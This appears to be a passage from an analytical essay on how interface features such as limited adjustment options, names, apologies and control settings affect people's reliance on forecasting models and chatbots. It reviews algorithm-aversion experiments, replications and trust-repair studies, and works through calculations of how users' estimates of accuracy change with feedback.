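| Airline passengers, online, 1,040 people | 4.3 ranks | 47% | 75% (up to 5 ranks each); 77% (any 10 of 20 forecasts) |
| Test scores, online, 816 people | 17.5 percentiles | 47% | 71% (up to 10 percentiles); 71% (up to 5); 68% (up to 2) |
| Supplementary study | 17.5 percentiles | 46% | 69% (up to 5 percentiles) |

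The airline experiment, in which people ranked American states by number of departing passengers, comes from an earlier draft by Dietvorst and colleagues. It was the second of four studies in that draft. The published paper has three, and its second study, which compared limits of 10, 5 and 2 percentiles, was the third in the draft.

People who could change the model's forecasts changed them less than they were allowed to. They moved the forecasts by an average of 5.00 percentiles when the limit was 10, 2.61 when it was 5, and 1.33 when it was 2. In the laboratory, only 39 per cent of those who could overrule ten forecasts overruled all ten.

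In both experiments on test scores, participants who could adjust the model made smaller errors on average and earned more than those who couldn't. The airline results were weaker. People who could change each forecast by up to 5 ranks did only marginally better than people who couldn't change anything (p = 0.097), and people who could overrule ten forecasts did no better (p = 0.82), although 77 per cent of them had chosen the model. On the forecasts they could overrule, those who used the model changed its forecast by an average of 4.17 ranks, nearly as much as its typical error. The few who turned the model down also forecast worse than those who turned it down in the group that couldn't adjust it, perhaps because they were more careless. Limiting the size of each change therefore seems safer than limiting the number of changes.

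A fourth group in the laboratory experiment made no choice. They saw the model's forecast for each student and could use it as they liked. Their forecasts differed from the model's by 8.18 percentiles on average, compared with 18.66 for the group that couldn't adjust the model, whose members all made their own forecasts without seeing the model's. Most chatbot users are in a similar position to the fourth group, since they can always read the answer and then do something else.

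### What two percentiles are worth

The result for the 2-percentile limit is the most surprising. Moving all 20 forecasts the full 2 percentiles in the right direction would cut the average error from 17.5 percentiles to 15.5. Participants moved them by 1.33 percentiles on average. If they had chosen the right direction 60 per cent of the time, their average error would have fallen by about 0.27 percentiles.

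The bonus scheme made the option to adjust worth even less. Participants earned 50 cents for an average error of up to 5 percentiles, and 10 cents less for each further 5, so any average between 15 and 20 paid 20 cents. At the error the researchers had announced, a change of two percentiles either way could not affect the bonus, though it could if the model's error on a particular set of 20 students fell near a boundary. Choosing the model over one's own forecasts mattered more. In a later study with the same task, people who relied on their own forecasts missed by 24.5 percentiles, which would earn 10 cents.

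Letting participants adjust the model's forecasts by up to 2 percentiles raised the share who chose the model from 47 to 68 per cent. If a person cares only about accuracy, this permission should sway her only if she thinks her own forecasts are better than the model's by less than 2 percentiles. Perhaps a fifth of the participants were in that position. But then a limit of 10 percentiles should have won over many more people, because it also suits those who think they are better by 5 or 8. It raised the share only to 71 per cent. With about 200 people in each group, the 3-point difference has a margin of error of about 9 points, so the size of the limit may still have had some effect.

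Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control over the outcome but care little about how much. The wording of the choices may also have made the adjustable options more appealing. In the laboratory experiment, the option without adjustments was to use "only" the model's estimates, and the descriptions of the adjustable options did not include that word. The researchers also had everybody type a sentence describing their option, so people in one group had just written that they could not change the model's estimates. That reminder, rather than the restriction itself, may have put some of them off.

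### What kind of cue this is

Within each experiment, the researchers used the same model for everyone and chose at random who could adjust its forecasts, so the option to adjust was no evidence of the model's accuracy (a likelihood ratio of 1). Unlike a cartoon nurse, the option changes what the user gets, and that change can be useful. A forecaster may know something the model doesn't, such as that a shop will close for repairs next week, and Dietvorst and colleagues note that large adjustments can improve accuracy in such cases. A limit of 2 percentiles rules out nearly all of that benefit, which makes the option close to an evidence-free cue.

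Letting users make small adjustments also seems to work differently from cues that make a system look better. In the laboratory study and the study comparing limits, participants estimated the model's error and rated their confidence in it after they had finished. The researchers found no interesting differences between the groups on these measures, although the share choosing the model had differed by 20 to 40 percentage points. Such differences did appear in their third study, where people saw results partway through. So reliance can rise substantially while trust, as measured by a questionnaire, stays about the same.

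A parent who trusts a chatbot because of its logo has a belief about accuracy that the logo doesn't support. A participant who prefers the adjustable model, by contrast, may have no false belief about it. She may simply dislike handing over a decision entirely, and be willing to give up some expected money to avoid it. The preference is odd in this case, because refusing the model reduced her accuracy by far more than the adjustments could make up for.

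The supplementary study suggests that the effect has little to do with algorithms in particular. The researchers offered some participants the forecasts of an ordinary past participant instead of the model's, and gave the same average error for both. Letting people adjust the forecasts by 5 percentiles raised the share who chose the person's forecasts from 21 to 41 per cent. This multiplied the odds of choosing the forecasts by about 2.6, whether they came from the person or the model. People may be more willing to commit to any source in advance if they can adjust the result slightly.

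### Replications

The best replication is *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025). The study was preregistered and used a different task, in which 280 people predicted a city's hourly bicycle rentals from the weather and the time. The model's predictions were off by about 80 bicycles on average. Among people who could adjust each prediction by up to 50 bicycles, 73.9 per cent chose the model, compared with 51.1 per cent of those who couldn't change its predictions (p = 0.003). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference is about 9 to 37 percentage points, which includes the increases Dietvorst and colleagues found online (21 to 30 points) but not those they found in the laboratory (41 and 44 points).

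The limit of 50 bicycles, like the earlier limit of 10 percentiles, was more than half the model's average error. The experiment therefore confirms that people like to be able to adjust a model, but doesn't test the more surprising finding that an almost worthless adjustment is enough.

Average errors were 128 bicycles for people who couldn't change the model, 110 for those who could adjust it within the limit, and 100 for a third group who saw every prediction and could change it freely. All three groups did worse than the model alone. The paper notes that 68 participants beat the model, 67 of whom had access to its predictions, and takes this as a sign that users can find and correct its shortcomings. This is weak evidence, because about 165 people could see and change the predictions, and roughly 40 per cent of them beat the model. Small, unskilled changes would also leave many people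 slightly ahead of the model after 20 predictions, and slightly more people behind it.

Bohlen and colleagues also tested whether people want to understand a model rather than control it. Half the participants saw graphs of how temperature, wind and the other factors affected its predictions. Among participants choosing whether to use the model, 63.9 per cent of those who saw the graphs chose it, compared with 60.2 per cent of those who didn't (p = 0.72). The margin of error is about 14 points either way, so a useful effect is possible, but one as large as the effect of adjustment is unlikely. Participants saw the graphs only once, before they knew they would have to choose, and may not have studied them.

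Cheng and Chouldechova (2023), in a paper also called *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, repeated the adjustment experiment with paid participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific. They reported difficulty reproducing the original results and confirmed them only in part. An earlier workshop paper, *The Challenges and Opportunities in Overcoming Algorithm Aversion in Human-AI Collaboration*, also discusses the problems of replicating such studies with online workers. The effect is probably real, given how often Dietvorst and colleagues and then Bohlen and colleagues found it, but its size may depend on who takes part.

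### Adjustments and accuracy

In the experiments above, participants who rejected the model had to rely on their own forecasts. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, removed that option. They asked 292 people in Switzerland, mostly students, to predict the same American test scores by choosing between recommendations from a statistical model and from another person. The two recommendations for a student never differed by more than 2 percentiles, and participants knew that both sources were equally accurate on average. One group had to submit the recommendation unchanged, while the other could change it as much as they liked.

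People who had to accept the recommendation unchanged chose the algorithm 66 per cent of the time, and people who could adjust it chose the algorithm 7 points more often. That is a much smaller rise than in the other experiments, probably because people could adjust the human's recommendations as well. The rise is also less certain than the reported p-value of 0.01 suggests. That value is about what one gets by treating all 1,168 choices as independent, but each person made four choices, and many chose the same source every time.

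Letting participants adjust the recommendations made them slightly less accurate but more confident in the predictions they submitted. Their average error was 18.0 percentiles, against 17.4 for those who couldn't make adjustments (p = 0.04), and their confidence was 48 on a 100-point scale, against 41.

The adjustments didn't help because participants couldn't tell which recommendations needed them. They changed 60 per cent of the recommendations that were at least 26 percentiles off and 64 per cent of those with smaller errors. If each change is counted as an attempt to flag a large error, d′ is about −0.1, slightly worse than guessing. When participants changed a recommendation, they also moved the badly wrong ones less, by 9.6 percentiles compared with 11.3 for the others.

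This is more reasonable than it sounds. Participants had the same nine facts as the model, so when its prediction of a student's score was far off, theirs usually would be too. An overseer with other information might do better, such as a nurse who can see the child for whom the chatbot is recommending a dose.

Sele and Chugunova connect their results with European law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect a person, and the AI Act, still a draft when they wrote, requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Their participants rated how often a human should monitor important algorithmic decisions, from 0 for never to 100 for always, and the average answer was 75. People may therefore take a human overseer as a sign that somebody will catch the mistakes, although the overseers in this experiment were, if anything, more likely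 to leave the worst ones uncorrected.

People can follow a wrong recommendation even when they are free to decide for themselves. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) had participants judge defendants with support from a supposed AI system. Participants received the support either before or after making their own judgement. In two experiments, incorrect support affected their decisions.

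### A model worse than its users

The earlier formula for final accuracy becomes very simple when people commit to a system before they see its answers. They can't pick out the right ones, so the cue raises their acceptance of right and wrong answers by the same amount, Δ. The change in final accuracy is then

Δ(p − q)

where p is the system's accuracy and q the user's accuracy without it. Suppose that an option to adjust raises the share of people who commit to a dosing chatbot by 23 points, from 47 to 70 per cent, and that the chatbot is right 80 per cent of the time. Among parents who would be right half the time alone, the option adds 6.9 points to final accuracy. Among paediatric nurses who would be right 90 per cent of the time, it removes 2.3 points. The option and the chatbot are the same for both groups.

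This leaves out the effect of the adjustments themselves. For forecasts, one can include it by working with average errors. Let u₀ be the share of people who use the model when they can't change it and u₁ the share when they can. Let M be the model's average error, S the average error of people working alone, and a the error that people add when they adjust the model. Then

change in average error = u₁a − (u₁ − u₀)(S − M)

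The first term is the damage from the adjustments, and the second is the gain from more people using the model. The table again uses the shares of 47 and 70 per cent, along with an error of 24.5 percentiles for people's own estimates and the 0.6 percentiles that adjustments added to the error in Sele and Chugunova's experiment.

| Model's average error | Average error without the option | Average error with the option | Change |
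|---|---|---|---|
| 17.5 percentiles (better than users) | 21.2 | 20.0 | −1.2 |
| 24.5 percentiles (as good as users) | 24.5 | 24.9 | +0.4 |
| 30 percentiles (worse than users) | 27.1 | 28.8 | +1.7 |

On these figures, the model has to beat its users by about 1.8 percentiles before the option to adjust helps. The threshold may be lower with a tight limit, since Sele and Chugunova let people make changes of any size and limited adjustments seem to do less damage. In their third study, Dietvorst and colleagues assigned people to a method for the first ten forecasts. Those who had to use the model's forecasts unchanged made significantly smaller errors than those who could change them freely (p = 0.02), but not than those who could change them by up to 10 percentiles (p = 0.53). Neither kind of adjustment improved on the model's forecasts, so the better results in the other experiments came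 from getting people to use the model.

A tight limit on adjustments is a disadvantage when the model is bad. A person who commits to a model and may move each forecast by only 2 percentiles can reduce an error of 40 percentiles to no less than 38. In return for that small adjustment, she has given up the option of ignoring the model and using her own judgement.

None of the experiments I have described so far tested a model of this kind. Each used either a model that was better than its users or sources that were equally accurate.

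Dietvorst and colleagues leave the study of less accurate algorithms to future research, but suggest that people might refuse to use one that was much worse. That is plausible if people know how inaccurate the algorithm is. The researchers told participants the model's average error, but a parent using a dosing chatbot usually has no such figure.

The experiments also used statistical models that forecast a number. Limiting adjustments to a few percentiles has no obvious counterpart in a chatbot's paragraph of advice, and chatbot users rarely have to commit to 20 answers before seeing any of them. The findings are therefore more relevant to whether people adopt a system than to whether they accept a particular answer.

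### Control over how the system works

Users can also have a say in how a system reaches its answers, which Cheng and Chouldechova call process control. They distinguish it from outcome control, a say in how the model's predictions are used in the decision. In their experiments, people were less averse to a model when they could choose its training algorithm, but not when they could choose which facts it took into account. Having both kinds of control reduced aversion no more than having either one alone.

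Choosing the training algorithm reassured people more than choosing which facts the prediction would use, even though most people know more about which facts matter than about training algorithms. Perhaps choosing an algorithm feels like the bigger decision.

Letting users choose a model can still improve accuracy for some of them. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* reports that people who choose a forecasting model often miss the best one but are good at avoiding the worst. It also reports that choosing the model can make people more satisfied and less inclined to alter the forecasts afterwards, which may be a benefit because alterations often make forecasts worse.

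*When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?* (Kawaguchi, 2021) reports a field experiment at a Japanese company that operates drinks vending machines. An algorithm advised workers on which products to stock. Although the workers had an incentive to increase sales, they were generally reluctant to follow the advice, and the main reason they gave was the extra work. They became more willing once the algorithm took their own sales forecasts into account.

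The workers may have liked having a say, but there are two other possible explanations. An algorithm that uses a worker's forecasts will tend to give advice closer to what she would have done anyway, so she has to change less to follow it. Its advice may also be better if she knows her machines. Similarly, a parent has good reason to trust a chatbot's dose more after telling it her child's weight, which is relevant to the dose, but not after choosing the chatbot's tone.

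### Controls that do nothing

In *The Illusion of Control*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) found that people were more satisfied with a social media feed when they were given settings for it, whether or not the settings worked. Users can't easily check whether such a setting works, because they don't know what the feed would have contained without it.

A later test, *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025), reports a placebo effect far smaller than the original one. Kristen Vaccaro co-wrote both papers, which makes it harder to attribute the difference to a rival team's hostility. Being satisfied with a feed is also very different from accepting a wrong answer, and neither study is evidence that a dummy setting would make a parent follow wrong dosing advice.

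Researchers have often explained such effects by an illusion of control, in which choosing makes people think a good outcome is more likely. In *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) trace the idea to studies from the 1970s, including Ellen Langer's work on lotteries, and test it in 17 experiments with 10,825 participants. Choosing rarely made people feel more likely to get what they wanted unless it actually improved their chances.

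Simmons also worked on the forecasting experiments, and the two sets of results are consistent. Participants who could move the model's forecasts by 2 percentiles did not rate the model as noticeably more accurate, but many more of them used it. If choice doesn't inflate people's expectations, a liking for control explains their behaviour better than a belief that their small changes would help.

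A useless control may do more harm after something goes wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues found that when a feed didn't match what users had expected, they often took responsibility, even if the settings were random. If a parent who has adjusted a chatbot's settings reacts the same way when it gives her a wrong dose, she may blame her choice of settings and trust the chatbot as much as before.

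## Whether the effect lasts once users see results

A parent using a dosing chatbot for the first time has little to judge it by except its name, its manner and its maker's claims. If a pharmacist then checks fifty of its answers for her, she knows how often it was right, and the name should matter much less. Most experiments on cues end before participants learn how accurate the system is. The few that go on longer have mixed results, partly because people don't respond to errors as they should according to a simple calculation.

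### How results should outweigh a first impression

Suppose, with invented figures, that a friendly name raises a user's first estimate of a chatbot's accuracy from 60 to 80 per cent, and that the chatbot is really right 70 per cent of the time. Suppose also that her first estimate counts for as much as 10 results she has seen for herself. After n results, her estimate is a weighted average:

estimate = (w × first estimate + n × share of results that were right) ÷ (w + n)

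Here w is the weight of the first estimate, which is 10. If the results match the chatbot's true accuracy, the estimates come together like this:

| Results seen | Estimate without the name | Estimate with the name | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 80% | 20 points |
| 10 | 65% | 75% | 10 points |
| 90 | 69% | 71% | 2 points |

How quickly a user's estimate approaches the system's real accuracy depends on w, the number of results her first estimate counts for. A famous brand might both raise that estimate and make her surer of it. If she started at 80 per cent and w were 50, she would still be at about 74 per cent after seeing 90 results, 70 per cent of them correct.

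The calculation applies only to cues that change what people believe about accuracy. If people like being able to adjust a forecast for its own sake, as the adjustment experiments suggest, they may keep that preference however many results they see.

Carter and colleagues make a similar prediction. They define trust as a person's confidence that she can predict when a machine will fail. A humanlike appearance may raise her expectations at first, but she then checks them against each result, so the advantage should soon disappear unless the humanlike feature helps her predict errors. They cite a study in which novices trusted robots with humanlike head movements more than robots without them, until the novices understood what the robots could do.

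Two other findings fit this. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) summarises a meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues (2021) of 69 studies with 7,769 participants, in which a robot's performance was the strongest predictor of trust. That doesn't show that cues stop mattering once people know how well a system performs. More direct evidence comes from Zhou and colleagues' capital-city games, where people made worse choices after seeing boosters on a few wrong answers, presumably because they had learned to discount boosters.

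### Trust after an error

People often react to a visible error far more strongly than the weighted average implies. In Roesler (2023), *Anthropomorphic framing and failure comprehensibility influence different facets of trust*, 51 people solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with an industrial robot that pointed to each disk they should move and where to put it. After three faultless rounds, participants rated the robot's reliability at 93.5 out of 100. It then gave one wrong instruction, and the rating fell to 66.2. Each round takes at least 15 moves, so the robot had given at least 45 correct instructions before its mistake, and about 98 per cent or more of its instructions were correct. Participants may not have meant their ratings as percentages, but 27 points is a large drop for one error.

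If errors have this much effect, a cue that reduced the resulting loss of trust could matter more than one that improved the first impression. The best-known claim that a cue can do this comes from *Almost human* (de Visser, Monfort and colleagues, 2016). In three experiments, participants received advice from a computer, an avatar or a human, and the advice gradually became less reliable. The more humanlike agents kept people's trust for longer, which de Visser and colleagues call trust resilience. The effect was stronger under greater uncertainty. Giving the agents humanlike ways of repairing trust largely removed the differences between them.

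Trust resilience would be useful with a good system that makes an occasional mistake. In these experiments, though, the advice really was getting worse, so a user who kept trusting it was slower to notice. Higher trust after an error also does not by itself show resilience, since the humanlike agent may have started with more trust. A resilient user would have to lose less trust than her starting point predicts. In the invented example, the user who saw the name is still 10 points ahead of the other user after 10 results, although both responded to the results in exactly the same way.

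Researchers have offered conflicting reasons why people might forgive a humanlike system. Madhavan and Wiegmann suggested that people forgive humans more readily than machines because they expect humans to make mistakes, whereas Einhorn proposed that people reject algorithms because they think humans can be perfect. Both accounts predict more patience with humans, so observing it doesn't show which is right, or whether either applies to software with a human name.

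Humanlike cues may instead reduce trust once a system fails. INSEAD Knowledge's *Could More Human AI Undermine Trust* argues that failure feels more like betrayal when an AI system seems able to act for itself. *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* describes an experiment by Lucas and colleagues in which a robot got to know people through friendly conversation and then made errors on a shared task. These people trusted it less than those who had skipped the conversation, perhaps because the chat had raised their expectations. In *Who Is to Blame?*, people who had failed at a game with a virtual partner afterwards trusted a doglike partner most. The researchers thought people had expected little of the dog and found it better than expected, but this explanation is doubtful because participants had not rated the dog as less trustworthy before the game.

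Later tests have given little support to trust resilience. *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents* replicated de Visser's design with 60 people, who guessed the meanings of 96 foreign words. They guessed alone, heard a recommendation from a human, a robot, a smart speaker or a computer, rated their trust in it and then gave a final answer. The recommendations went from always right to always wrong in four steps. Trust declined differently for different agents, but there was little evidence that trust in any of them was resilient. The 96 words were split among 16 combinations of agent and reliability, so each participant probably saw only about six words per combination, and the study could have missed a small buffering effect.

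Roesler also tested the effect of a name by telling half the participants that the robot was a colleague called Paul and the other half that it was a tool with the model name PR-5. Trust fell from 84.8 to 64.3 out of 100 after the failure, with no significant difference between the two descriptions. This is weak evidence that a name doesn't protect trust after a failure, because the study fell short of its planned sample size and participants did not rate Paul as more humanlike than PR-5. But they said they understood better how Paul worked (3.02 against 2.59 on a four-point scale), although the two robots were equally easy to understand. If this result holds up, a name could make people think they can foresee a machine's errors when they can't.

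### Apologies

An apology after a mistake is also a cue. If a chatbot apologises whenever a user complains, the apology gives no evidence about whether it will repeat the mistake, though it may make the user feel better about the system. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) measured trust in a robot before and after a planned failure on construction-style tasks, and again after the robot apologised with expressions and sound. The apology improved people's feelings about the interaction but only partly restored their belief that the robot was reliable. The paper recommends that a robot also correct its error, which would give users some evidence about its reliability.

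The effect seems to fade after repeated failures. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) describes work by Esterwood and Robert in which a robot failed three times and tried an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise. After the third failure, none of these fully restored people's view of its ability or integrity. Apologies, explanations and promises did about equally well, and denials did worst. But three failures in a short session are easy to remember, while a parent who gets three wrong doses in two years may not connect them or know that all three were wrong.

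### Choosing again after feedback

The adjustment experiments are the clearest test of whether a feature's effect lasts beyond the first choice. In their last study, Dietvorst and colleagues had 818 people make two rounds of ten forecasts of students' test scores. In the first round, half had to use the model's forecasts unchanged, a quarter could adjust each one by up to 10 percentiles, and a quarter could change them freely. Participants then learned the average error of their ten forecasts and chose whether to make the second round's forecasts with the model alone, on their own, or with the model plus adjustments.

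Of the people who had been able to make changes, 30 per cent chose the model alone, compared with 12 per cent of those who had not been able to. The margin of error on that difference is about 5 or 6 points. Having the option to adjust therefore made people more willing to give it up, which is surprising if they valued control for its own sake. In every group, though, the most popular choice was the model with adjustments.

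Only the people who had used the model unchanged became significantly less satisfied and less confident once they learned their score, although their forecasts had been slightly more accurate than those of people who could make changes. A score near the model's average error gave them little reason for disappointment, because the researchers had told everyone that average at the start.

The difference in second-round choices may have another explanation. In the first round, people who used the model unchanged saw its forecasts but made none of their own. The others had to decide ten times whether the model was wrong, and may have learned how hard that is. They had more confidence in the model than in themselves, while those who had only seen its forecasts expected their own error to be lower than the model's. Dietvorst and colleagues mention this possibility. If it is right, practice at the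 task made people trust the model, and an interface that let people practice forecasting without using their forecasts might have worked as well.

Participants also received only a single average as feedback. It didn't show which forecasts were bad, and for people who had made changes, it combined the model's errors with their own. Participants didn't learn how they would have done alone. In the 2015 experiments on algorithm aversion, people saw the algorithm's errors one by one and became less willing to use it. In this study, the statistics reported for the second round imply that only about one person in six chose to forecast without the model. Perhaps people forgive a poor average more easily than a series of individual errors, but everyone in this study had the option to adjust the model's forecasts, so the two results are not directly comparable.

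A feature that keeps users satisfied after they see bad results is useful when the model performs better than they do, but if the model performed worse, the feature would keep them using it for longer.

### When users see no results

The weighted average assumes that the user finds out whether each answer was right, but often she doesn't. The table continues the invented example, in which the chatbot is right 70 per cent of the time and the user has asked it 90 questions.

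| What the user finds out | Estimate without the name | Estimate with the name | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each of the 90 answers was right | 69% | 71% | 2 points |
| Whether 10 of them were right | 65% | 75% | 10 points |
| A third of the errors; she assumes the other answers were right | 87% | 89% | 2 points |
| As above, but the name reassures her and she notices only a ninth of the errors | 87% | 95% | 8 points |

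In the third row, the effect of the name has almost gone, but both users think the chatbot is much better than it is. Researchers who compared their trust after 90 questions would correctly find that the cue's effect had faded with experience, but might wrongly conclude that experience had corrected their trust. In the fourth row, the name affects how much the user checks, and therefore which results she sees, so the gap never closes, however long she uses the chatbot. Something like this could happen if trusting a system means no longer monitoring it, and Ding and colleagues did find that people who checked citations trusted the answers less.

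Good outcomes may be a poor substitute for checking an AI system's answers. For example, a parent might ask a chatbot what dose of medicine to give a child with a fever. The fever will usually fall overnight whatever the parent does. If it falls after 90 per cent of right doses and 85 per cent of slightly wrong ones, and the dose had an 80 per cent chance of being right, a good night raises that chance to only about 81 per cent. Counting good nights as successes therefore gives the parent almost no evidence that the chatbot is accurate.

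Rare errors are hard to learn from even when users would notice them. A chatbot that is wrong once in 100 answers will give 20 right answers in a row about 82 per cent of the time, and one that is wrong five times in 100 will do so about 36 per cent of the time. After such a run, a user who had thought the two equally likely should be about 70 per cent sure of having the better one. To be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below one in 100, the user would need about 300 right answers in a row, which would take about 30 years at ten questions a year.

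Someone who consults a chatbot once about a tenancy dispute keeps whatever estimate of its accuracy she formed from the interface, and even one checked result would shrink the 20-point gap only to about 18. Experiments that give participants no feedback are a fair model of this kind of use, but a poor model of programming with a coding assistant, where mistakes often show up within minutes when the program fails to run.

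### Months of use

Very few studies of deployed assistants vary a cue and follow the same users for months. Roesler's participants spent about 35 minutes in the laboratory, and those of Dietvorst and colleagues made 20 forecasts. Conclusions about whether a cue wears off therefore mostly apply to a single session. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* recommends longer trials on working sites, and reports that participants aged 18 to 24 quickly lost their repaired trust, even within the study's short sequence of tasks.

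A company with a popular chatbot could run the missing experiment by giving some users a chatbot with a name and others the same chatbot without one for six months. It would have to count the users who left, because if wrong answers drive people away, those who remain will be the ones who never got a wrong answer or never noticed it, and a survey of them would show high trust in both versions.
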